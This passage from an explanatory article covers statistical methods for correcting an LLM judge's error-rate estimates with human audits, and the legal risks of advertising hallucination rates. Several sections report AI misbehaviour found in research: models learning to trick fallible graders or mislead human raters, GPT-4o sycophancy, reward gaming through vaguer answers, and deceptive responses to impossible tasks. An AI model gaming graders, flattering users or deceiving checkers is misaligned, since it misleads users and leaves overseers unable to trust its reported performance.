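The audit alone gives an error rate of 52 ÷ 500 = 10.4 percent, with a standard error of 1.37 percentage points. The raw rate covers 100,000 answers, so its standard error is only 0.10 points. But that standard error only measures uncertainty in how often the judge flags answers, and a larger sample doesn't make the judge more accurate.

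The judge may check whether a claim is true or only whether the source documents support it. The human reviewers label truth in either case, so comparing their labels with the judge's flags also identifies supported claims that are false and unsupported claims that are true.

### Using the judge's sensitivity and specificity

In the audit, the judge flagged 38 of the 52 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 73.1 percent. It left 424 of the 448 correct answers unflagged, a specificity of 94.6 percent. With e as the true error rate, the raw rate follows the same formula as the complaint rate:

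raw rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e).

Collecting the terms that contain e gives

raw rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × e,

and solving for e gives

e = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the shop, this is 0.0664 ÷ 0.6772 = 9.8 percent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it.

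The shop's judge would flag 5.4 percent of answers even if all of them were correct, so the raw rate can't fall below that level. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true error rate at which the bias changes direction. For this judge, that point is 16.6 percent. The raw rate is too high when the true error rate is below it and too low when the true error rate is above it, because missed errors then outnumber false alarms.

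The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct answers as often as it flags wrong ones. Dividing by a J below 1 magnifies any mistake in the numerator. If the judge's specificity were 95.6 percent instead of 94.6, the estimated error rate would be 11.1 percent instead of 9.8.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how uncertain the corrected figure can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity (94.1 percent) and specificity (96.9 percent) lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on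 only 32 people without HIV.

The shop has 448 correct answers from which to estimate specificity, but its corrected rate still has a standard error of 1.68 points, compared with 1.37 points from the audit alone. The formula uses the audit only to estimate the judge's accuracy, and leaves out the direct evidence that 52 of 500 randomly sampled answers were wrong.

Lee and colleagues also work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the human labels alone. Their condition requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be at least about 85 percent when half of all answers are wrong, assuming the two are equal and the number of flags is unlimited. The requirement rises to 93 percent when 10 percent of answers are wrong and 98 percent when 2 percent are. None of the seven judges they compared with people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena met the condition, although one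 judge did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

An operator without an audit can still try a range of plausible values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. If sensitivity is between 65 and 80 percent and specificity is between 93 and 96 percent, a raw rate of 12 percent implies a true error rate between 6.8 and 13.1 percent. Specificity cannot be below 88 percent in this example, because the judge would then flag more than 12 percent of answers even if all of them were correct.

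### Using the average difference between judge and people

Another correction needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the raw rate and subtract the average amount by which the judge overstated errors in the audit:

estimate = raw rate − (flags in the audit − errors in the audit) ÷ audited answers.

For the shop, this is 12.0% − (62 − 52) ÷ 500 = 12.0% − 2.0% = 10.0%. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. If the audit is a random sample of the month's answers, the estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the judge is. The judge can also output a number instead of a flag, so the shop could use one minus the grounding score.

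To find the standard error, take the difference between the judge's verdict and the people's for each audited answer. It is +1 for the 24 false alarms, −1 for the 14 missed errors and 0 for the other 462 answers. These differences have a variance of 38 ÷ 500 − 0.02² = 0.0756, and the flags in the full month have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The standard error then follows from

SE² = 0.0756 ÷ 500 + 0.1056 ÷ 100,000,

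which gives 1.23 points. The second term contributes less than 1 percent of the total, so running the judge on a million answers would hardly help.

The correction can make matters worse if the judge is poor. With 60 false alarms in the audit instead of 24, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, compared with 1.37 for the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the flags count:

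estimate = audit rate + λ × (raw rate in all answers − raw rate in the audit).

The judge flagged 12.4 percent of the audited answers but only 12.0 percent of all answers. The audit therefore happened to contain slightly too many flagged answers, and probably slightly too many wrong ones. If λ is 0, the shop ignores this and uses the audit alone; if λ is 1, it gets the earlier estimate of 10.0 percent. The most precise weight is

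λ = covariance of flags and errors ÷ [variance of flags × (1 + audited answers ÷ all answers)].

The coefficient here is 0.0631 ÷ (0.1086 × 1.005) = 0.58. The estimate becomes 10.4 − 0.58 × 0.4 = 10.2 percent, with a standard error of 1.06 points.

The tuned weight of 0.58 equals the difference between the error rates for flagged and unflagged answers in the audit, which were 61.3 percent and 3.2 percent. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the month's traffic gives 0.12 × 61.3 + 0.88 × 3.2 = 10.2 percent again. The method therefore amounts to estimating the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged answers, as the shop might do for different topics.

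| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 12.0% | 0.10 | 11.8% to 12.2% |
| Audit alone | 10.4% | 1.37 | 7.7% to 13.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.8% | 1.68 | 6.5% to 13.1% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 10.0% | 1.23 | 7.6% to 12.4% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.58 | 10.2% | 1.06 | 8.1% to 12.3% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds beyond the example. When the audit is a large random sample of the same answers, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be.

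They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with human labels for a random tenth of each dataset. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide. The shop would see a much smaller gap, because those datasets had only about 40 to 50 human labels each and their judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, compared with 0.68 for the shop's judge. The raw rates did worst, and for some pairs of chatbots their intervals never contained the true value.

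### Why a mediocre judge saves few labels

Without a judge, the shop would have to check about 820 random answers to get a standard error of 1.06 points. The judge's 100,000 verdicts therefore replace only about 320 human labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited flags, the best possible correction multiplies the value of each human label by

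1 ÷ (1 − ρ²).

For the shop's judge, ρ² is 0.39, which multiplies the value of each label by 1.65. Doubling the value of a label would take a ρ² of 0.5, and multiplying it by ten would take a ρ² of 0.9.

The shop can tell from the flags almost exactly how many answers the judge would pass, but not how many of those are wrong. Its estimate that 3.2 percent of unflagged answers are wrong depends on the 14 errors people found in the audit, so more flags don't make it more precise. Because unflagged answers make up 88 percent of traffic, they account for about half of the remaining variance.

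Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased correction can save more than half the human labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The shop's judge assesses 92.4 percent of answers correctly, slightly better than the assistant's 89.6 percent accuracy, but still saves less than half the labels. An operator could save more by giving the judge information that the assistant lacks, such as the customer's order record.

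A poor judge can have a high agreement rate. One that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would agree with people on 89.6 percent of the shop's answers. Agreement also doesn't show the direction of the bias. The shop's judge disagrees with people on 38 of 500 answers. If all 38 were false alarms, the judge would flag 18.0 percent of the audit sample, and if all were missed errors, it would flag 2.8 percent. An agreement rate, such as OpenAI's reported 75 percent, therefore can't be used to correct an error rate.

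In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared how many human labels a Rogan–Gladen correction and a simple random audit would need to reach the same precision. Using the judge took fewer labels in only six of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

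This result is partly due to the formula. Rogan–Gladen discards the error rate found in the audit, whereas the tuned prediction-powered method uses it. With a large enough audit, the tuned method can't do worse than the audit alone. Choi and colleagues also assume that the operator can choose how many wrong and correct answers to label, which requires knowing beforehand which answers are wrong. With very small audits, even the tuned method can perform poorly, because the operator has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels.

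### Checking flagged answers more often

The shop knows the judge's verdicts before the audit, so it can also use them to choose which answers people check. In this method, called two-phase sampling, the judge assesses every answer and then people assess a selected part. Suppose the shop checks 250 of the 12,000 flagged answers and 250 of the 88,000 unflagged ones. At the error rates found in the random audit, people would find about 153 wrong answers in the flagged group and eight in the unflagged group.

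Each flagged answer had a 1 in 48 chance of selection, so it represents 48 answers. Each unflagged answer had a 1 in 352 chance and represents 352. The estimated number of wrong answers is

153 × 48 + 8 × 352 = 7,344 + 2,816 = 10,160,

or 10.2 percent of the month's total. If the shop forgot the weights, it would report 161 ÷ 500 = 32.2 percent, about three times too much.

Forgetting the weights also distorts the judge's measured performance. Its sensitivity would appear to be 153 ÷ 161 = 95.0 percent and its specificity 242 ÷ 339 = 71.4 percent. With these figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an error rate of −25 percent. Unweighted prediction-powered inference gives −5.8 percent. An error rate can't be negative, so the mistake is easy to notice here. If the shop had oversampled flagged answers only slightly, the result could be wrong but look plausible.

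The same thing happens with user flags. In the complaint example, customers complained about 305 of 100,000 answers, and 125 of those 305 were wrong. If the shop checked all 305 and added them to its random audit of 500, the error rate would appear to be 177 ÷ 805, or 22 percent. The shop should instead divide the month's answers into those with a complaint, those with only a judge's flag, and those with neither, so that every answer has one known chance of selection. If it checks every complaint, each one counts once, and the 125 errors add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Complaints are too few to make the overall estimate much more precise.

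Splitting the 500 labels equally between flagged and unflagged answers gives a standard error of 1.05 points, about the same as a random audit with the tuned weight. The most precise division, called Neyman allocation, assigns labels to each group in proportion to

share of traffic × √[error rate in the group × (1 − error rate in the group)].

For the shop, that means checking 137 flagged and 363 unflagged answers, which lowers the standard error to 0.95 points. Flagged answers make up 27 percent of this sample, which is more than their 12 percent share of traffic but far less than half.

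Checking the same number of answers from each group can make the estimate much less accurate when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 points with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.41 points with the ideal allocation.

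Because the shop doesn't know the groups' error rates in advance, it could check ten answers from each group first and use the results to decide how many more to check in each. Pooling the two rounds as if they were one random sample can bias the estimate, because the first round's results determined the size of the second. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the errors in the first round exactly and using the second round only to estimate how many errors remain.

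Because the operator sets the chances of selection, weighting doesn't require a good model of how the judge's verdicts relate to human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* combines weighting with such a model, so that if the model is wrong, the estimate loses precision but stays valid. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result after accounting for the full cost of the evaluation. The shop's figures support this advice, since even the ideal allocation reduces the standard error by only about a tenth of a point.

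Checking only flagged answers would be a much more serious mistake, because the shop couldn't calculate the judge's sensitivity or the total error rate. The 153 wrong answers among 250 flagged ones would suggest only that at least 7.3 percent of the month's answers were wrong. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes the same problem in medical research, when doctors confirm a diagnosis only after a positive test.

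### Where the methods disagree

The ranking by Chen and colleagues assumes that the audit and the flags come from the same month's answers. Many operators will want to reuse an old audit, and then the methods can give very different results. In the first row below, the true error rate has doubled to 20 percent since the shop's audit, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In the second row, the error rate is still 10 percent, but the judge's specificity has fallen from 94.6 to 90 percent, perhaps because a new version of the assistant paraphrases more.

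| Change since the audit | True rate | Raw rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Prediction-powered, λ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More wrong answers | 20.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Lower specificity | 10.0% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because of cases like the first row. When the error rate changes, the judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same, but the average difference between the judge and people usually has to change. Prediction-powered inference would therefore understate the increase until the shop ran a new audit. The tuned weight performs worst here because it relies most heavily on the old audit.

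Rogan–Gladen loses this advantage if the judge's behaviour changes, as in the second row. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this behaviour can vary a lot. Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B to judge two smaller models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On mathematics, the judge's J was similar for both models, at 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. Because J was so low for Gemma 3 on biology, the Rogan–Gladen interval for its accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100 percent.

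*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach and builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. This could suit a team whose past audits have always put specificity between, say, 93 and 96 percent, but the estimate would be misleading if specificity fell outside those limits with a new model.

For a monthly error rate, the shop can avoid most of this dispute by auditing some of each month's answers and using the tuned method. Rogan–Gladen is more useful between audits, if there is good reason to think the judge, the assistant and the mix of questions have stayed the same.

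Changes in the mix of questions matter because a judge may be better at some topics than others. Suppose 30 percent of the shop's answers about warranties are wrong, and the judge catches only 40 percent of those, with a specificity of 98 percent. The judge would flag 13.4 percent of all warranty answers. If the shop corrected that figure using the judge's overall sensitivity and specificity, it would get a warranty error rate of 11.9 percent instead of the true 30 percent.

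The overall estimate can still be right, because a random audit includes warranty answers in their usual proportion. But to get a separate rate for warranty answers, the shop needs to audit enough of them to calculate their own correction.

### Running the audit

People checking answers for truth need evidence that the judge may not have had. For the shop, that means the rules in force on the day of the answer, the customer's order record and the whole conversation. They also need a label for answers they can't settle. If they left 15 of the 500 answers undecided, besides the 52 they found wrong, the audit rate could be anywhere from 10.4 to 13.4 percent before allowing for sampling error. Dropping the undecided answers would assume they were wrong as often as the rest, but difficult answers may well be wrong more often.

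The auditors shouldn't see the judge's verdict. If they saw it and accepted it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, they would count 12 false alarms as errors and pass seven real errors, finding 57 wrong answers instead of 52. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be 88 percent instead of 73, and prediction-powered inference would correct the raw rate to 11.0 percent instead of 10.0. If the auditors always accepted the verdict, the raw rate would not be corrected at all.

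In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked an automatic judge without seeing its labels or which model had written each answer. The researchers sampled similar numbers of items from each level of the judge's scores, and they caution that the resulting agreement doesn't describe the judge's average performance on all its output. The shop could hide the same information from its checkers and mix flagged and unflagged answers in random order, so that an answer's position doesn't reveal whether it was flagged.

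The shop also has to keep the audit separate from any work on the judge. If it rewrites the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the 500 human labels, the judge will be more accurate on those answers than on the rest of the traffic. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a predictor and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The shop could use last month's audit to improve the judge and this month's to correct its verdicts.

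Even careful auditors make mistakes. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in texts generated from data, and considered only 45.3 percent of the marks correct. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. In the longer summaries, one group marked 176 errors and the other 154, but their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when any overlap between marked passages counted as a match. Both tasks required people to locate each error, which is harder than deciding whether an answer contains one, so the shop's auditors should agree more often.

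The effect of auditors' mistakes depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose auditors catch 90 percent of wrong answers and mark 2 percent of correct ones as wrong. An audit rate of 10.4 percent then corresponds to a true rate of 9.5 percent. But if only 2 percent of answers were wrong, they would report 3.8 percent, almost double the true rate. Checking more answers would not reduce this bias.

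Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct for the auditors' own mistakes. The shop would first need a better-informed group to recheck some of the labels and estimate the auditors' sensitivity and specificity. Without that recheck, the shop can't separate the auditors' mistakes from the assistant's using only one label per answer. Having a second auditor independently label part of the sample, with an expert to settle disagreements, would at least show which labels are uncertain.

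Errors that both the judge and the auditors miss also distort the corrections. Suppose both relied on the outdated delivery page, and ten of the 424 answers that neither marked as wrong were in fact false. The true error rate in the audit would be 12.4 percent instead of 10.4, and the judge's sensitivity would be 61 percent instead of 73. All the corrections would still give about 10 percent, because they treat the auditors' labels as correct. Adjusting for the auditors' mistakes wouldn't necessarily help, since the usual method assumes that the judge and the auditors err independently.

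The shop can look for such errors by having someone recheck a random 100 of the 424 answers against what customers paid and received. If two were wrong, the estimated number of errors in the whole audit would rise by 424 × 0.02 = 8.5, and the estimated error rate would rise from 10.4 to 12.1 percent. With only 100 answers rechecked, however, the increase could be anywhere from half a percentage point to six.

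## Comparing versions and publishing the rate

Suppose the shop switches its assistant to a newer model, and over the next month the automatic judge flags 8 percent of answers instead of 12 percent. Nobody has audited the new answers yet, so the shop corrects the raw rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the last audit. The estimated error rate falls from 9.8 to 3.9 percent.

However, the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot. The old model might have invented a whole returns rule, while the new one might quote the right page but get one condition wrong. The new model may also keep closer to the wording of the policy pages, so the judge raises fewer false alarms. The last column below shows what the same raw rate would mean in that case. All the numbers are invented.

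| | Old model | New model, old correction | New model, fresh correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 12.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Specificity | 94.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Estimated error rate | 9.8% | 3.9% | 8.7% |

If the judge had treated the new answers like the old ones, a fall in errors from 9.8 to 8.7 percent would have lowered the raw rate only to 11.2 percent. The rest of the drop comes from the judge behaving differently on the new answers. The raw rate can even fall while errors increase. With a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, a raw rate of 8 percent would mean that 13.5 percent of answers were wrong.

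Prediction-powered inference can't make the old audit usable either. It estimates an error rate of 6.0 percent with full weight on the flags and 7.8 percent with the tuned weight, and it would give the same estimates if the rate had really fallen to 3.9 percent.

A new audit of 200 random answers would probably show which rate is correct. People would find about 17 errors if the true rate were 8.7 percent and about eight if it were 3.9 percent.

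### Other changes between two measurements

The judge can change while the assistant stays the same, for example when a supplier updates the judge's underlying model. In the shop's audit, the judge flagged 38 of the 52 wrong answers and 24 of the 448 correct ones. Suppose that after an update, it flags 36 of the same 52 wrong answers and nine of the same 448 correct ones. The judge is now better overall, but on traffic with a 10 percent error rate, its raw rate would drop from 12.1 to 8.7 percent, and a manager who saw only the monthly chart would think the assistant had improved.

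Some assistants also change between releases. The GPT-5 system card describes a router that sends each question to a faster or a slower model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. When a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller model takes over. In OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts, 9.6 percent of the faster model's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5 percent of the slower model's. If those rates applied to every question, raising the slower model's share of claims from 10 to 30 percent would lower the overall rate from 9.1 to 8.1 percent, even though neither model had changed.

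A new version may also write longer answers. OpenAI reports that responses on a set of health conversations averaged 2,676 characters for GPT-5.2 and 3,311 for GPT-5.4, an increase of 24 percent. If the number of claims in the shop's answers grew by the same proportion, from seven to about 8.7, the share of answers with at least one error would rise from 13.2 to 16.1 percent, assuming that 2 percent of claims are false in both versions and that errors are independent.

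Changes in what customers ask can hide an improvement. In this invented example, the new version is better on both topics, but it runs in January, when many people write about faulty Christmas presents.

| | Old version, November | New version, January |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, delivery and returns | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Errors, warranties | 20% | 16% |
| Warranty share of answers | 10% | 25% |
| Errors, all answers | 2.9% | 4.6% |

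With November's mix of topics, the new version would have had an error rate of 2.3 percent. That figure is better for comparing versions, while 4.6 percent is the error rate of the answers customers received in January. The adjustment corrects only for differences the shop has recorded. If January's warranty questions were also harder than November's, the comparison would still be unfair to the new version.

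The shop can avoid much of this by running both versions at once and assigning customers to them at random. Both groups then ask their questions in the same weeks, under the same policies. The judge's error rates may still differ between the two versions, so each group needs its own audit sample.

### Judges related to the assistant

A language model used as a judge may favour answers it wrote itself, which researchers call self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models evaluate summaries written by themselves, other models and people. They found that training a model to recognise its own summaries also made it favour them more, roughly in proportion to how well it recognised them.

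A judge model distorts an error rate more by missing its own factual errors than by preferring its own style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of missed errors. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies, so using a judge from another supplier reduces the problem without removing it.

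Suppose the shop tests two models that are each wrong in 10 percent of answers. The judge comes from the same family as model A and catches only 60 percent of A's errors, with a specificity of 96 percent, but performs on model B's answers as it did in the shop's audit. The raw rates are 9.6 percent for A and 12.1 percent for B, so A appears to make a fifth fewer errors. Correcting both rates with the same sensitivity and specificity would widen the apparent gap, to about 6.3 percent for A and 10 percent for B.

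Self-preference in a grader can favor the older model. When OpenAI used o3 to grade answers by o3 and gpt-5-thinking, any leniency of o3 towards its own answers would have made the improvement look smaller. The newer model still made less than a fifth as many errors, so this bias can't explain the gain. Errors that gpt-5-thinking shares with o3 could still have inflated the gain, and measuring by how much would require truth labels from another source.

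### A routine for each release

The shop can keep its 500 audited answers as a frozen reference set, together with the people's labels, the policy pages and the order records from the day of each answer. Each week, it runs the judge on the whole set. Language models can give different verdicts on the same text, so the shop should first repeat the run several times to learn the normal variation. A change larger than that means the judge has changed. If the results stay within the normal range, the judge still treats old answers as before, but it could be missing most of the new model's errors.

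When the shop replaces the judge, it can run both judges on the same live answers for a month. Suppose the old judge flagged 12 percent of last month's answers and flags 11 percent of this month's, while the new judge flags 8 percent. Three points of the apparent drop from 12 to 8 percent then come from the switch. To find out which judge is closer to the truth, people can check extra answers on which the two disagree, weighting the results to account for each answer's chance of selection. They also need to check some answers on which the judges agree.

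Each release then needs a fresh audit. For a direct comparison of two versions, it helps to have both answer the same questions. Suppose people check the answers to 400 questions. The old version is wrong on 40 and the new one on 32, and 24 of these questions defeat both. The versions then differ on 24 questions, 16 in favour of the new one and eight in favour of the old. With b and c for these two numbers and n for the number of questions,

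difference = (b − c) ÷ n

SE² = [b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n².

The difference is 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If each version had answered a separate set of 400 questions, the standard error would have been 2.0 points, and the shop would have needed almost three times as many labels to reach the same precision. The interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the new version may not be better.

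When OpenAI compares models in its GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 system cards, it gives results for the latest versions of the older models. These results may differ from the ones it published at launch, so a reader who takes the old figure from an old card and the new figure from a new card may be comparing results from two different tests.

Reading individual cases can also expose a false alarm about a new version. OpenAI had a monitor check its models' written reasoning for problems such as misconduct, and compared the monitor's verdicts with a separate grader's. On two groups of tests, the monitor did much worse with GPT-5.4 Thinking than with GPT-5 Thinking. Staff who read the disputed cases concluded that much of the decline may have come from the monitor and the grader applying different standards. OpenAI will leave both groups of tests out of future cards until it improves them.

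### When the measure becomes a target

So far, the judge has only monitored the assistant. Many operators also want to use it to improve the answers, which changes what they can learn from its flags.

Suppose 10 percent of the assistant's drafts are wrong, and the shop makes the assistant rewrite every flagged draft until the judge passes it. At the sensitivity and specificity found in the audit, about 27 wrong drafts and 852 correct ones out of every 1,000 pass the first time. If each rewrite is like a new draft, 3.1 percent of the answers that customers receive are wrong. The filter removes more than two thirds of the errors, so it is well worth having. But because the judge has passed every delivered answer, the raw rate among them is zero, and the judge can't measure the errors that remain.

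Training a model on a judge's verdicts creates the same difficulty less visibly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If answers score well when the judge doesn't flag them, the model can improve its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that the judge overlooks. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 system card that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because doing so successfully earns a high reward. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

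Human judges can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win human approval on reading questions and programming tasks. People who had three to ten minutes to check each answer approved more answers after the training, although the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming tasks. Those models are old now, but if a developer has trained a model on quick human judgements, another round of them may still miss the same errors. Auditors therefore need more time or better evidence than the original raters had.

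The best-known failure of this kind involved user ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

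Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update against the existing model on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This test was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, since thumbs ratings had also helped to train it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the numbers were positive. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

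OpenAI published no factual error rates for the update, so the episode is evidence about ratings rather than hallucinations. Before the episode, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. In response, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination, even when the evidence comes from proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the user tests look good.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by researchers at Meta, reports that when an automatic factuality score was the only reward, models learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. Such answers make fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers also rewarded detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six sets of questions, and the answers became 23 percent more detailed. The added rewards discourage vague or irrelevant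 answers, but a model could still learn which false claims an automatic checker tends to accept.

An operator can look for such effects by comparing a test that resembles the training with one that doesn't. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, such as questions about an image that wasn't there, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. On questions about charts with the images removed, 9 percent of its responses were deceptive, compared with 87 percent of o3's. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable and poorly specified questions built by other researchers. There, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53 percent of the cases in which it should have abstained, compared with 44 percent for o3. AbstentionBench may simply be harder, but an operator who saw only the chart results would expect too large an improvement on other kinds of questions.

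Live measurements can provide another check. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages, gpt-5-main's average score was 64 percent lower than that of the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. The improvement therefore extended beyond the test messages. But if OpenAI used the same scoring method throughout, the live figures could still exclude forms of flattery that the method doesn't detect.

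The shop can filter answers with the judge and learn from complaints while still measuring errors, as long as it keeps the audit labels out of both the filtering and the learning.

### Advertised rates and the law

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment plans for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, or fewer than one per 100,000. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" below the same figure. The Texas attorney general alleged that such claims were false, misleading or deceptive, and that they had led four major hospitals to give Pieces their patients' data.

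Pieces and the Texas attorney general settled in September 2024. The law firm WilmerHale summarizes the terms in *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces also agreed not to misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk of injury from an inaccurate output.

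A settlement doesn't establish that the advertised rate was wrong. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately.

Such a rate would be very hard to verify by hand. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to show that fewer than one in 100,000 contained one. At five minutes each, that is more than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers caught only half the severe errors, they would have to check twice as many summaries. An automatic judge would be faster, but one that wrongly flagged one correct summary in 10,000 would produce a raw rate ten times the advertised limit.

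The same difficulty affects other very small rates. From re-run conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. An automatic judge labeled the outputs, and the four decimal places reflect the size of the sample, not the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged just one acceptable output in 5,000, about 20 of those 47 would be false alarms.

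The word "severe" matters as much as the number. A system could make a severe error in one of every 100,000 summaries and a minor error in one of every ten. Without a definition of "severe" and a stated unit, a hospital can't tell whether a wrong dose counts as severe, or whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or patients.

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, alleged that Workado had falsely advertised its AI Content Detector, a tool for recognising text written by AI, as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing had found that it was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado had developed the underlying model to classify academic text, although it sold the tool for blog posts and other everyday writing. The shop could make the same mistake by advertising a hallucination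 rate from a benchmark whose questions are very different from its customers' questions. Under the FTC's final order, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detectors when it makes the claim, and must keep that evidence.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that incorrect outputs alone wouldn't necessarily break the law, but a company could deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely those errors are. For a US operator, the main legal risk in publishing a rate is therefore claiming more than the evidence supports. The FTC has also become less willing to act against AI tools merely because somebody could misuse them.

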